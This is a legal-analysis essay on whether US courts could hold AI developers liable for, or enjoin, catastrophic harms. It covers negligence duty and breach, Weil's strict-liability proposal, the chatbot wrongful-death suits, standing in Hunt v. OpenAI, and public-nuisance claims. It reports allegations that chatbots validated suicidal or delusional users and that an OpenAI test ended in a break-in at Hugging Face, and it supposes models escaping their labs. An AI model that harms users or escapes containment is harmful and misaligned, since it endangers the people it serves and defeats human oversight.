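The policy of preventing future harm gives developers a better argument. Groban worried that drug companies would stop investigating backup drugs for fear that the results would be used against them in court. Ramakrishnan has the same worry about AI. Society depends on developers to look for dangers, but a developer that looks hard creates evidence against itself. But Groban relied partly on the extensive federal oversight of drugs. The United States has no comparable oversight of AI, so removing the duty would leave the public with less protection than it has with drugs.

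Courts also consider the burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community. Gilead had estimated that finishing the trials and bringing the new drug to market would cost about $100 million, and the court thought it excessive to legally require such spending on an uncertain drug. Frontier developers can afford to spend much more than that on secure testing. Halting development would be a far heavier burden, and it would also fall on others, including patients who might have benefited from AI-assisted medicine.

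The last factor, insurance, favours the developers because Anthropic has said that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident. This factor is slightly perverse, because a worse potential disaster is harder to insure, which weakens the case for a duty to prevent it.

I expect California's courts to recognise a duty to test and contain models carefully, at least where the harm is physical. A duty not to build them seems unlikely after *Gilead*. The same complaint might fit both descriptions, so the lawyers will argue over how broadly to define the category of conduct. If the plaintiff asks for a halt to development, it becomes harder to avoid the broader definition, which covers building the models at all.

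### How much care is enough?

Once a duty exists, the plaintiff must show a breach. Judge Learned Hand, who also wrote the opinion in the 1932 tugboat case, gave the best-known test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose with nobody on board. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L):

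B < P × L

In practice, the relevant probability is how much the precaution would reduce the risk. Ramakrishnan, making a different point, gives figures for a case in which a catastrophe would cost $200 billion and a developer can choose among three safety regimes that leave different amounts of risk. The table compares each regime with the one above it. Its last column assumes that all the probabilities are 100 times lower.

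| Regime | Total cost | Remaining risk | Added cost | Expected loss avoided | Avoided if risks are 100 times lower |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | $0 | 2% | – | – | – |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $8 million |

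On the original figures, a careful developer would pay for the comprehensive regime, because the last $150 million spent on it avoids an expected loss of $800 million. The comprehensive regime stops being worth its cost if those figures overstate the risk by more than about five times, and the advanced regime does at 25 times. If the risks are 100 times lower, only the basic regime is worth its cost. A jury therefore needs only a rough idea of the probability, but experts on AI catastrophe disagree about it by much more than a factor of five.

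The test does help plaintiffs in one respect. They can prove that the developer was probably careless without proving that the disaster would probably happen. A 1% chance of a $200 billion loss is more than enough to require a $10 million precaution. Amodei's one-in-four estimate looks too low for the "more likely than not" standard, but it would be very high under this test if a court accepted it as the probability of a particular harm.

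A halt is much harder to justify. Suppose a six-month pause would cost a developer $20 billion and the disaster would cost $500 billion. The pause would be justified only if it lowered the probability of the disaster by more than four percentage points. Delaying the disaster by six months would achieve little. The developer would also argue that a less careful rival might take the lead.

The formula stops being useful when the possible harm is extinction. If each of eight billion lives is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American regulators use, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of that loss would justify spending $80 billion to prevent it, but nobody can tell a one-in-a-million chance from a one-in-a-billion chance of something that has never happened. The defence can use the same reasoning to claim that a pause would delay cures for millions of people. Jurors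 do not have to do this arithmetic. Under California's standard instruction, they decide what a reasonably careful person would have done in the same situation, which may not be any easier.

### Naming the precaution and proving causation

The plaintiff also has to say what a careful developer would have done differently. After an accident this may be fairly simple, because investigators can find out who ignored a warning or connected a test machine to the internet. Falling short of common industry practice is also strong evidence of negligence. The plaintiff doesn't need to explain what happened inside the model. Courts judge careless drivers without understanding their brains, and in suits over car designs they look at the manufacturer's policies, decisions and accident rates. Ramakrishnan thinks they can do the same with AI.

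He would also let a jury infer carelessness from the model's behaviour alone when a malfunction is clear enough. The law already permits this inference in some accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". The classic example is a barrel of flour that falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The proposal would save injured people considerable expense, but it cannot help a plaintiff who sues before an accident has happened.

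Such a plaintiff may have to argue that the only adequate precaution is not to build the model. Courts occasionally accept this kind of argument. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Lord Reid, one of the British judges in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), thought that people should not play cricket at a ground if they could not do so without creating a substantial risk. But the woman hit by the ball lost her case because balls rarely left that ground. American judges can also rule that there is no duty when a plaintiff claims that merely making a product is negligent, and *Gilead* suggests that California judges would be tempted to do so.

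To prove causation, a plaintiff must show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury, not just that the developer was careless and its model caused the injury. Suppose a developer skips a month of safety tests and its model later helps a terrorist. The plaintiff must show that the tests would have revealed the danger and that the developer would then have fixed the model or withheld it. Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Ramakrishnan discusses, argues that this will be difficult because AI models are opaque.

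Ramakrishnan replies that judges relax the ordinary rules when they would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs. His examples include *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that lacked a lifeguard. No one saw how it happened, so California's Supreme Court made the motel prove that the lack of a lifeguard did not cause the deaths. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court let a woman sue several makers of a drug although she could not tell which had made the pills her mother took, and divided liability by market share.

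These cases would help some victims of AI more than others. The makers in *Sindell* had sold essentially the same drug, whereas models differ in what they can do and how easily they can be misused. Even identifying the model may be difficult. A company that runs a model on its own servers can keep a record of what users ask, but one that publishes the weights cannot see what people do with their copies. A developer might also argue that a criminal who used its model would otherwise have used a competitor's. If a model escaped from its developer's own computers, most of these problems would not arise, so that would be the best first case for a plaintiff. Before any harm occurs, though, there is no cause for a judge to trace, and the dispute is about whether the proposed precaution would work.

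### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil, who also favours punitive damages, would avoid much of this by making developers strictly liable, so they would pay for the harm however careful they had been. Courts already impose strict liability for some abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. To decide whether an activity qualifies, they consider how large the danger is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, and how valuable and common the activity is. Van der Merwe and colleagues thought that frontier AI could conceivably qualify, but warned that judges are reluctant to add to the list.

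Weil's main argument is that negligence liability depends on a precaution the developer failed to take, and some AI failures may not involve one. If a model behaves dangerously in a way that current science can neither predict nor prevent, the developer may have taken every precaution a careful company could and still have created the danger. Strict liability would make the developer pay anyway, which would give it a reason to scale back development as well as to take more care.

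Ramakrishnan answers that training or releasing a model despite such a danger can itself be careless. He found no case in which a developer argued that its model's behaviour was impossible to prevent. In the suit over Adam Raine's death, OpenAI says instead that it tested GPT-4o thoroughly. California has also barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. His argument is convincing about juries, since few would sympathise with a company that knowingly released something uncontrollable. It is less convincing about judges, who may never let a jury hear the argument that a company should not have trained a model at all.

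He also objects that developers do not receive all the benefits of their models. A company that pays for every misdiagnosis but earns nothing from most of the lives its medical chatbot saves may withdraw the chatbot. Weil proposes subsidising the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any government could target the subsidies precisely enough, and he is probably right about general-purpose models, whose uses are too varied to list. The objection is weaker against a rule limited to the most dangerous capabilities, but someone would then have to decide which capabilities qualify, which is difficult because some, such as finding weaknesses in software, help both defenders and attackers.

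He also objects that bankruptcy limits how much a developer can lose. If the developer in the earlier example has $5 billion in assets, it can lose no more than that. Under strict liability, the basic regime then costs it $10 million plus a 1% chance of losing everything, for an expected cost of $60 million. The expected cost is $75 million for the advanced regime and $205 million for the comprehensive one, so a developer that counts only its own money would choose the basic regime. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better because a developer that takes enough care may avoid liability entirely.

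His figures only partly support this. If a jury would accept the advanced regime as reasonable, the developer saves money by adopting it, since $50 million is less than $60 million. If the jury would require the comprehensive regime, the developer is better off keeping the basic one and risking ruin. Its expected loss with no precautions is only $100 million, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make a $200 million regime pay for itself under either rule.

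Existing doctrine is a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal. Courts have generally refused to impose strict liability on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users, and an activity in common use cannot qualify under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread until they no longer seem unusual. But a company that trains and tests a model in its own data centre is using it, not selling it, and only a handful of companies can train at the frontier. Strict liability is therefore more plausible for a model's escape from a laboratory than for the misuse of a chatbot. Even so, Weil's rule would only settle who pays after harm occurs. It would let companies train models as long as they compensated the people harmed, much as the law lets people blast rock as long as they compensate the neighbours.

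### What courts have decided in the chatbot cases

Suits over suicides and killings are producing the first rulings on whether AI companies owe anyone a duty of care. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a Florida mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her 14-year-old son killed himself. Ruling on a motion to dismiss, a federal judge let her negligence claim go ahead and held that the chatbot was a product, so product liability law could apply too. The case and four related ones settled in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had been careless and no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

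The largest group of cases is in California. In February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy agreed to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). The suits come from several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. In its order, the California Superior Court (2026) found the cases complex, recommended San Francisco as the venue and paused the suits until a trial judge was assigned. It did not decide whether OpenAI owed the plaintiffs a duty.

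The plaintiffs allege, but have not proved, that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes one complaint, over the death of a man named Shamblin, which alleges that OpenAI failed to take reasonable care because ChatGPT gathered extensive information about his suicidal thoughts and kept validating them. OpenAI disputes causation in the Raine case, saying the boy was already mentally ill.

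The Connecticut case is closer to catastrophic risk because one of the people who died was not the chatbot's user. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. ChatGPT had allegedly validated his belief that she was spying on him, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Her estate sued in state court and his in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the federal suit, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He ruled only on whether the state case made the federal one unnecessary, not on the merits of the claims against OpenAI.

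A San Francisco judge acted faster for a woman who said her former boyfriend was using ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI had suspended his account the day before she sued. Within about a week, Judge Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked and give her lawyers his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The protection was temporary, and the judge did not find that OpenAI owed her a duty. But the case shows that a court will step in before an injury when the plaintiff can identify the dangerous person, the likely victim and a simple precaution. People who fear an AI catastrophe usually cannot identify any of the three.

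The Florida State University suits could produce the most relevant ruling, because the victims were strangers to OpenAI and the alleged wrong was helping a criminal. OpenAI says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it asked a federal judge to dismiss three suits, arguing that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in late November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*). OpenAI would find it harder to argue that it could not have known about the Tumbler Ridge suspect's plans, since it had reportedly flagged that suspect's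 account months before the shooting.

If the Florida judge finds a duty to the shooting victims, people who fear AI-assisted bioterrorism will have a useful precedent, because their claim also depends on whether a developer is responsible for what its users do to strangers. If OpenAI wins because factual information carries no liability, developers will make the same argument about instructions for making a pathogen. Neither result would settle much about a model that escapes during testing, where there may be no user or conversation.

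OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT is not a product could also weaken its defense in California. In *Gilead*, Groban doubted that manufacturers owe any duty beyond keeping their products free of defects. Such a limit would protect a developer whose model counted as a product and had no defect. If a model is not a product, the ordinary duty of care applies. A California trial judge reasoned this way about social media platforms in 2023, holding that they were not products and letting the negligence claims against them continue.

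## Can anyone sue before the catastrophe happens?

A federal court can dismiss a lawsuit over a feared AI catastrophe solely because the plaintiff has not yet suffered a loss. Most plaintiffs in the chatbot cases had already lost a relative. State courts apply their own, often looser, rules about who may sue, so a plaintiff's chances depend heavily on which court hears the claim.

### The federal test for standing

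Article III of the US Constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". Under *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and actual or imminent. The plaintiff must also show that the defendant's conduct caused the injury and that a favourable ruling would probably remedy it. The conservationists in *Lujan* objected to American support for foreign projects that threatened endangered animals. Two of them had visited the animals' habitats and meant to return some day. The Supreme Court held that they faced no imminent injury because they had made no plans to go.

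The Supreme Court has not made entirely clear how likely a future injury must be for someone to sue over it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights workers feared that the government would intercept their calls to people abroad. The justices held, five to four, that a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". Taken literally, that would rule out almost any suit to prevent an accident. But the majority acknowledged in a footnote that the court had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and later decisions treat this as an alternative. Plaintiffs can fail this looser test too. In 2024 a federal judge in New York refused media outlets an injunction against OpenAI because they had not shown a substantial risk that ChatGPT would reproduce their articles word for word, according to JURIST's *US judge dismisses media outlets’ copyright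 suit against OpenAI* (2024).

The court's most important recent decision on standing is *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which doctors who opposed abortion challenged the rules for an abortion drug they did not prescribe. All nine justices agreed that the doctors lacked standing, because a sincere moral or policy objection is not an injury. The court added that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose the defendant's actions. Many people who want to halt AI development are in a similar position, since they object strongly to something that has not yet hurt them.

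### *Hunt v. OpenAI*

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer and AI safety campaigner in Hawaii, sued OpenAI in federal court there in May 2025, representing himself. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he wrote that he had spent two years trying to persuade the state legislature to act. He wanted OpenAI to stop offering its products in Hawaii until it adopted safety measures it had already endorsed, including the promise about computing power that Florida cited a year later.

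His amended complaint made five claims under Hawaii law: public nuisance, breach of the public trust, defective design, failure to warn and negligent design. Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed all five on 17 September in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025).

Otake started with the likelihood of injury. Hunt had alleged that AI "could" eliminate professional jobs, that tourism faced "potential" disruption, and that AI systems "may" misrepresent Hawaiian culture. Otake emphasised these words and concluded that none of the harms was certainly impending. She did not discuss whether any of them was a substantial risk. Doing so would probably not have changed the result, since the allegations she quoted did not indicate how likely the harms were.

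In July 2026, a California federal judge also objected to the word "could", in a suit by Google users over what its Gemini assistant "could have" learned from their messages. Vivian Wen, an associate at a law firm that defends technology companies, reads the decision as requiring plaintiffs to allege what an AI tool did, not what it could do. But the judge also pointed out that the users could remove the risk by turning the feature off, an option people don't have when the risk comes from a model someone else is training.

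Otake also found the harms too general because Hunt had not explained how they would affect him differently from anyone else in Hawaii. Hunt replied that he was an expert on AI safety and that Hawaii's Supreme Court accepts expertise and long involvement in an issue as grounds to sue. Otake answered that the federal test is stricter, and that knowing a lot about a danger does not give a person a stake in it.

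OpenAI also challenged the remedy, arguing that its rivals could go on offering similar systems in Hawaii, and Otake agreed that Hunt had not shown how an order against one company would help. This objection is weaker for some harms. If one company's agents keep breaking into other people's computers, stopping that company helps even if its rivals carry on. But Hunt had asked only for an order covering Hawaii, which would not protect people there from a model that escaped from a laboratory in California.

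OpenAI also argued that regulating AI is a political question, which courts must leave to Congress and the president. Otake declined to rule on this because she was dismissing the case anyway and a new complaint might change the issue. *Hunt* therefore gives no guidance on whether judges may decide such cases at all.

The ruling is also a weak precedent on extinction. Hunt quoted warnings about existential risk, but Otake considered injuries such as lost jobs, misinformation and inequality, not mass deaths. Another plaintiff could distinguish the case on that ground, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

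Otake let Hunt rewrite every claim except the one based on the public trust, a duty that Hawaii's constitution places on the state, not on private companies. Hunt filed a new complaint and again asked for an immediate order against OpenAI. On 9 October, Otake told the company to respond (Mealey's, *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order*, 2025). OpenAI answered that Hunt still described only potential harms and that an order against it would not cure them (Mealey's, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction*, 2025). The legal press does not appear to have reported a ruling since.

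### The class actions of 2023

Otake quoted Judge Vince Chhabria's remark in *Cousart v. OpenAI* (2024) that plaintiffs worried about AI were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". Developers will probably quote it again, but *Cousart* was not a ruling on standing. Software engineers had sued over privacy, and Chhabria dismissed their complaint because it contained "swaths of unnecessary and distracting allegations", according to *OpenAI gets dismissal of privacy lawsuit filed by software engineers* (Hughes, 2024).

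*Cousart* grew out of an earlier case. In June 2023 anonymous plaintiffs filed Clarkson Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which accused OpenAI and Microsoft of taking people's personal data from the internet to train AI. They also asked the court to freeze commercial access to the products and further development of them until OpenAI had set up an independent council to approve new uses, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. On 5 September another firm, Morgan & Morgan, filed a similar suit for two other people, *Class Action Complaint* (2023), which became *Cousart*. Ten days later the June plaintiffs dropped their case without giving a reason, as *Makers of ChatGPT Facing Lawsuit Over Alleged Theft of Consumer Data* (2023) reported.

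Both complaints compared AI to a plane that over half of the experts surveyed gave at least a 10% chance of crashing and killing everyone on board. The article that the September complaint cites for this says half, not over half. The comparison had little to do with claims about personal data, since a company could stop collecting people's data without making its models any safer. Chhabria's impatience is understandable. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Status of all 28 copyright suits v. AI* (2024) reports that a judge handling an overlapping suit against Google cited Chhabria's concerns when she dismissed that complaint too. She allowed the plaintiffs to refile, and they did.

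No judge in these cases decided whether a 10% chance of extinction, properly alleged, would be enough for standing.

### How large must the risk be?

A pesticide case gives some idea of whether people can sue before the harm happens. In 2004 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) allowed continued production of methyl bromide for certain uses. The chemical damages the ozone layer, which lets in more of the radiation that causes skin cancer. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group with nearly half a million members, challenged the rule. Its expert expected the rule to cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers across the country.

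The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies, first threw the case out. It did so because it spread the harm over 145 years and found each person's risk trivial, according to a panel of lawyers in *Risky Business* (Leiter, 2008). Ten deaths over 145 years among 300 million Americans is an annual risk of roughly one in four billion per person. EPA then told the judges that they should have used the lifetime risk, even though their mistake had won the agency the case.

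In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit first held that the Council lacked standing to challenge an EPA rule, then reversed itself on rehearing. The lifetime risk of nonfatal skin cancer from the rule was 1 in 200,000 by the industry's estimate and 1 in 129,000 by EPA's. The court inferred that two to four of the Council's members would get cancer as a result, and held that this was enough for standing. The Council then lost on the merits.

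Now suppose that a group of 500,000 people could prove that AI development carries a 3% chance of human extinction during their lifetimes. Each member's risk would be 6,000 times the industry's figure in the ozone case. But cancer strikes people more or less independently, so if each of *n* members faces a risk *p*, the chance that at least one of them is harmed is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Extinction would kill all of a group's members or none, so the chance that it harms at least one of them is *p*, the probability of extinction, however many people join.

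| | Ozone rule (industry estimate) | Ozone rule (EPA estimate) | AI extinction (assumed) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Risk to each member | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 129,000 | 3 in 100 |
| Expected victims among 500,000 members | 2.5 | 3.9 | 15,000 |
| Chance that at least one member is harmed | 92% | 98% | 3% |

A judge who wanted near certainty that somebody in the group would suffer would accept the ozone claim and reject the extinction claim, while one who considered the danger to each person might do the reverse. The second approach fits current law better. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the US Supreme Court refused to let an environmental group rely on the statistical likelihood that some unnamed member would be harmed. A group must now identify a member who has standing, and a named person with a 3% chance of being killed has a much better claim than one with a 1-in-200,000 chance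 of a treatable cancer.

The main obstacle is therefore proving the risk, not its size. In the ozone case, both sides relied on a model built by EPA's own expert and differed only about the details. Estimates of extinction risk from AI, by contrast, come mostly from asking experts, who disagree enormously. Federal judges have already dismissed as speculation the fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth, and many would be tempted to treat fears about AI the same way. Even on a motion to dismiss, a judge need not accept guesses presented as facts, and by trial the plaintiff needs evidence. A narrower danger, such as AI agents breaking into a hospital's network, would be easier to prove because similar break-ins have happened.

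The plaintiff must also isolate the defendant's share of the risk. In *Public Citizen v. NHTSA* (2007), a dispute over tyre safety, the D.C. Circuit said both the increase in risk and the resulting total must be substantial. Brett Kavanaugh wrote that opinion and later, as a Supreme Court justice, wrote *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*. Suppose stopping one developer would lower the chance of extinction from 3% to 2.9%. That reduction of 1 in 1,000 would be 200 times the industry's figure for the ozone rule. But no one can measure the risk finely enough to show the difference, and the developer would argue that its rivals would take its place.

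Amanda Leiter, who worked on the ozone case for NRDC, told the panel that courts should not use a threshold of this kind. She argued that it measures only how likely the harm is, not how bad it would be or how many people it would affect. Her objection seems especially strong for extinction. But if judges let a large enough harm make up for any probability, however small, they would have the same problem as with Learned Hand's formula, because anyone who predicted a terrible enough harm could sue.

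Some plaintiffs argue that fear of a future harm has already injured them. Shortly after *Public Citizen*, other judges on the D.C. Circuit accepted that people had standing because they spent less time outdoors for fear of pollution from plywood factories. *Clapper* makes this argument much harder, because the Supreme Court held that people cannot manufacture standing by spending money to avoid a harm that is not certainly impending. Under that rule, buying a generator and a year's supply of food in case of an AI catastrophe would not give someone standing in federal court.

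### Is a harm to everyone personal to anyone?

An injury can be personal even when many people share it, as the US Supreme Court said of mass accidents in *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016). If a failure of the power grid kills a million people, each of them has suffered a personal injury. OpenAI's lawyers would argue that a danger to all of humanity is the most general grievance there could be, but by that reasoning those million deaths would be a general grievance too. Hunt had difficulty with this part of the test because he complained about changes to Hawaii's economy and culture. A plaintiff with a well-founded fear of being killed has a better answer to it.

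Judges also have a political reason to avoid ruling on harms that everyone shares. Voters who all face the same danger can elect people who will deal with it, whereas a small group that the majority ignores may have only the courts. This reasoning works reasonably well for AI, but only if there is time to hold an election and pass laws before a disaster.

*Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) is the most helpful Supreme Court decision for plaintiffs. The state wanted EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and the agency replied that this would make little difference while other countries' emissions kept growing. The justices let the case proceed by five votes to four. "The risk of catastrophic harm, though remote, is nevertheless real," Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority, and it was enough that regulation would reduce that risk to some extent. An AI plaintiff would use the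 same reasoning against a developer who says its rivals will continue anyway.

Hunt tried this argument. Otake replied that Congress had specifically authorised challenges to EPA's decisions, which relaxes the usual standing requirements, and that Hunt was not relying on any such right. Massachusetts also had the advantages of being a state and of having already lost some of its coast to the rising sea. Leiter suspected that the lost coastline helped win over Justice Anthony Kennedy, whose vote decided the case. The AI equivalent would be existing damage, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, which plaintiffs could present as the start of something larger.

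Chief Justice John Roberts dissented in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, arguing that a harm to humanity as a whole is not particular to anyone. None of the five justices in the majority is still on the court, so it might well side with him today. Even a plaintiff who proves a personal injury may lose because the court decides it has no power to order the remedy, as happened to the young people in the climate case *Juliana v. United States*.

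### Who can avoid the federal test?

Article III does not bind state courts. Hunt might have had a better chance in one, if he was right about Hawaii's rules, but he thought a dispute about interstate commerce belonged in federal court. The four nonprofits sued the five developers in state court in San Francisco, although California's Unfair Competition Law lets private plaintiffs sue only if they have lost money or property. The woman who got her former boyfriend's ChatGPT account blocked also sued in a California state court, but she could name the person she was afraid of, so her claim might have survived in federal court too.

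State attorneys general are in the strongest position to sue, since they generally don't have to show a personal injury. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had tested dangerous technology without enough safeguards and misled the public, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI's spokesman complained that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major laboratory has found. Bonta can base his case on an event that OpenAI has described in detail, so he doesn't have to persuade a judge that a catastrophe is coming.

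A company or person already harmed by an AI incident can also sue, even in federal court. Hugging Face is the obvious candidate, but it worked with OpenAI to deal with the breach and has stayed out of the litigation. A nonprofit called LASST has sued OpenAI instead, alleging that the company switched off safety filters during the tests and failed to supervise the tests. LASST says it can sue under the Unfair Competition Law because it spent staff time and money responding to the incident, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. A federal judge might reject that argument under *Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine*, especially if most of the money was spent on advocacy.

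A plaintiff who has already been harmed must still show a real threat of future harm to get an injunction. In *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983), a man whom police had choked during a traffic stop could seek damages but not an injunction against chokeholds, because he could not show that officers would probably choke him again. Hugging Face would have to show a real threat of another attack. Repeated incidents would help, but they would support an order for safer testing much better than an order to stop building stronger models.

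### When a developer moves the case to federal court

A suit filed in state court can still end up in federal court. Besides the federal-law argument that OpenAI tried in Florida, a defendant can generally remove a case to federal court on the ground that the parties come from different states and more than $75,000 is at stake. Neither ground looks promising in the main AI suits. An attorney general's suit on a state's behalf cannot qualify on the second ground, because a state does not count as a citizen of itself. The nonprofits' case does not qualify on that ground either. They sued in California, where four of the five developers have their headquarters, and a defendant cannot use the second ground when it or a co-defendant is at home in the state where the plaintiff sued.

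To move the case to federal court, the developers would have to rely on federal law. They could argue that an order to halt AI development would interfere with national security and foreign policy. Oil companies made similar arguments when cities and states sued them over climate change, and federal appeals courts repeatedly sent those cases back to state court. A developer that tests models for the government might also invoke a statute that lets people acting under federal officers remove cases to federal court, though the statute would be harder to apply to its training of commercial models. Defendants have 30 days from receiving a complaint to remove the case, so the deadline in the nonprofits' case could not fall before 12 December.

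If a developer did get the case into federal court and then successfully argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the judge would ordinarily have to return the case to state court, because a federal court without jurisdiction over a removed case must send it back rather than dismiss it. The developer also has the burden of showing that the case belongs in federal court, so attacking the plaintiffs' standing at all would be awkward. Hunt had no such protection because he filed in federal court himself. The outcome is less predictable when plaintiffs seek both damages and an injunction, since a federal judge might keep the damages claim but find that they have no standing to ask for the injunction.

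Removal can still help a developer by causing delay. OpenAI removed Florida's suit on 2 July 2026, and the state accused it of stalling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida also asked for its legal costs. In reply, OpenAI cited three earlier suits by states against technology platforms, in which federal judges had sent the cases back but refused to make the companies pay because removal had not been unreasonable. Judge Cannon did not return Florida's case until September, ten weeks after removal, which is a long delay if AI is improving as fast as Florida says. The state filed its motion to restrict new models later that month.

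The difference between state and federal standing rules also affects who can reach the US Supreme Court. If plaintiffs who don't meet the federal test win in state court, the judgment can stand. Under *ASARCO v. Kadish* (1989), the developer can ask the justices to review any federal issue in the case, because the judgment against it is an injury. If those plaintiffs lose, they usually cannot seek review, because they still lack standing under Article III. The justices are therefore more likely to consider a state-court claim over a future catastrophe if a developer has lost.

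## Can public nuisance and unfair competition law support a claim?

Public nuisance and unfair competition law are better suited than negligence to a plaintiff who wants to prevent a disaster, because the usual remedy under either is an order to stop the conduct. Public officials can also sue under both without showing that they were injured themselves. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which concerns the Hugging Face break-in, relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and on a section of its Civil Code that lets public officers abate (end) a nuisance.

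The four nonprofits cannot use nuisance law so directly. A private plaintiff in California can sue over a public nuisance only if it has suffered a special injury, usually one different in kind from the public's, and a charity worried about AI would struggle to show such an injury. The nonprofits sued under the UCL instead, and in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) they argue that the UCL forbids creating a public nuisance.

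### What makes something a public nuisance

Public nuisance began in twelfth-century England, where the king used it against people who encroached on royal property or blocked public roads and rivers. Courts later applied it to diseased animals, mosquito ponds and fireworks in the street. *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson* (Beck, 2022), a critique of recent nuisance suits, quotes a well-known complaint that judges had stretched the word to cover a frightening advertisement and a cockroach in a pie.

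California's definition is broad too. A nuisance includes anything that injures health or interferes with the comfortable use of property, and it is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must also be substantial and unreasonable, as the state's Supreme Court explained in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), where it upheld an order against gang members who had taken over a San Jose neighbourhood. An interference is unreasonable if its harm outweighs the social value of the defendant's conduct.

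Much therefore depends on which conduct the judge weighs. Bonta argues that the potential harm outweighs the social value of unsafe testing, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This comparison favours the state, because testing can continue without the unsafe practices. OpenAI could reply that it removes safeguards in some tests to find out what a model can do, which is itself safety work. But it could do that work in a better-sealed environment.

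The nonprofits want to stop development itself, so the judge in their case would have to weigh the benefits people would lose if new models were never released. Even Bonta wrote in his complaint that AI could bring scientific breakthroughs. The industry also drew $366 billion of venture capital to California in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These economic gains would not outweigh a serious risk of mass death, but the judge would first have to find that the risk is serious.

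### Harm that has not happened yet

A danger can be a nuisance before it hurts anyone. The traditional example is explosives stored in the middle of a city, which the authorities can have removed before any fire because the neighbours are already at risk. A plaintiff would want to make the same argument about training a dangerous model. It would be harder to make because experts disagree about whether a model now in training could kill anyone, whereas nobody disputes that explosives can.

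When the danger is less certain, the plaintiff has to prove an anticipatory nuisance. Judges have traditionally refused to ban an activity in advance unless it would almost certainly become a nuisance. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Illinois Supreme Court asked whether serious harm was highly probable. The case concerned a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine, where experts expected the ground to sink and the chemicals to escape. For that reason, the court upheld an order that closed the site and made the company dig up the buried waste. Amodei's one-in-four odds of catastrophe would probably fail that test.

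Justice Howard Ryan, one of the Illinois judges, agreed with the result but wanted a more flexible rule, under which a more severe potential harm could be less probable and still justify relief. His approach would help AI plaintiffs a great deal, and it follows the same logic as Learned Hand's formula for negligence. But he wrote only for himself, and a California judge doesn't have to follow his opinion.

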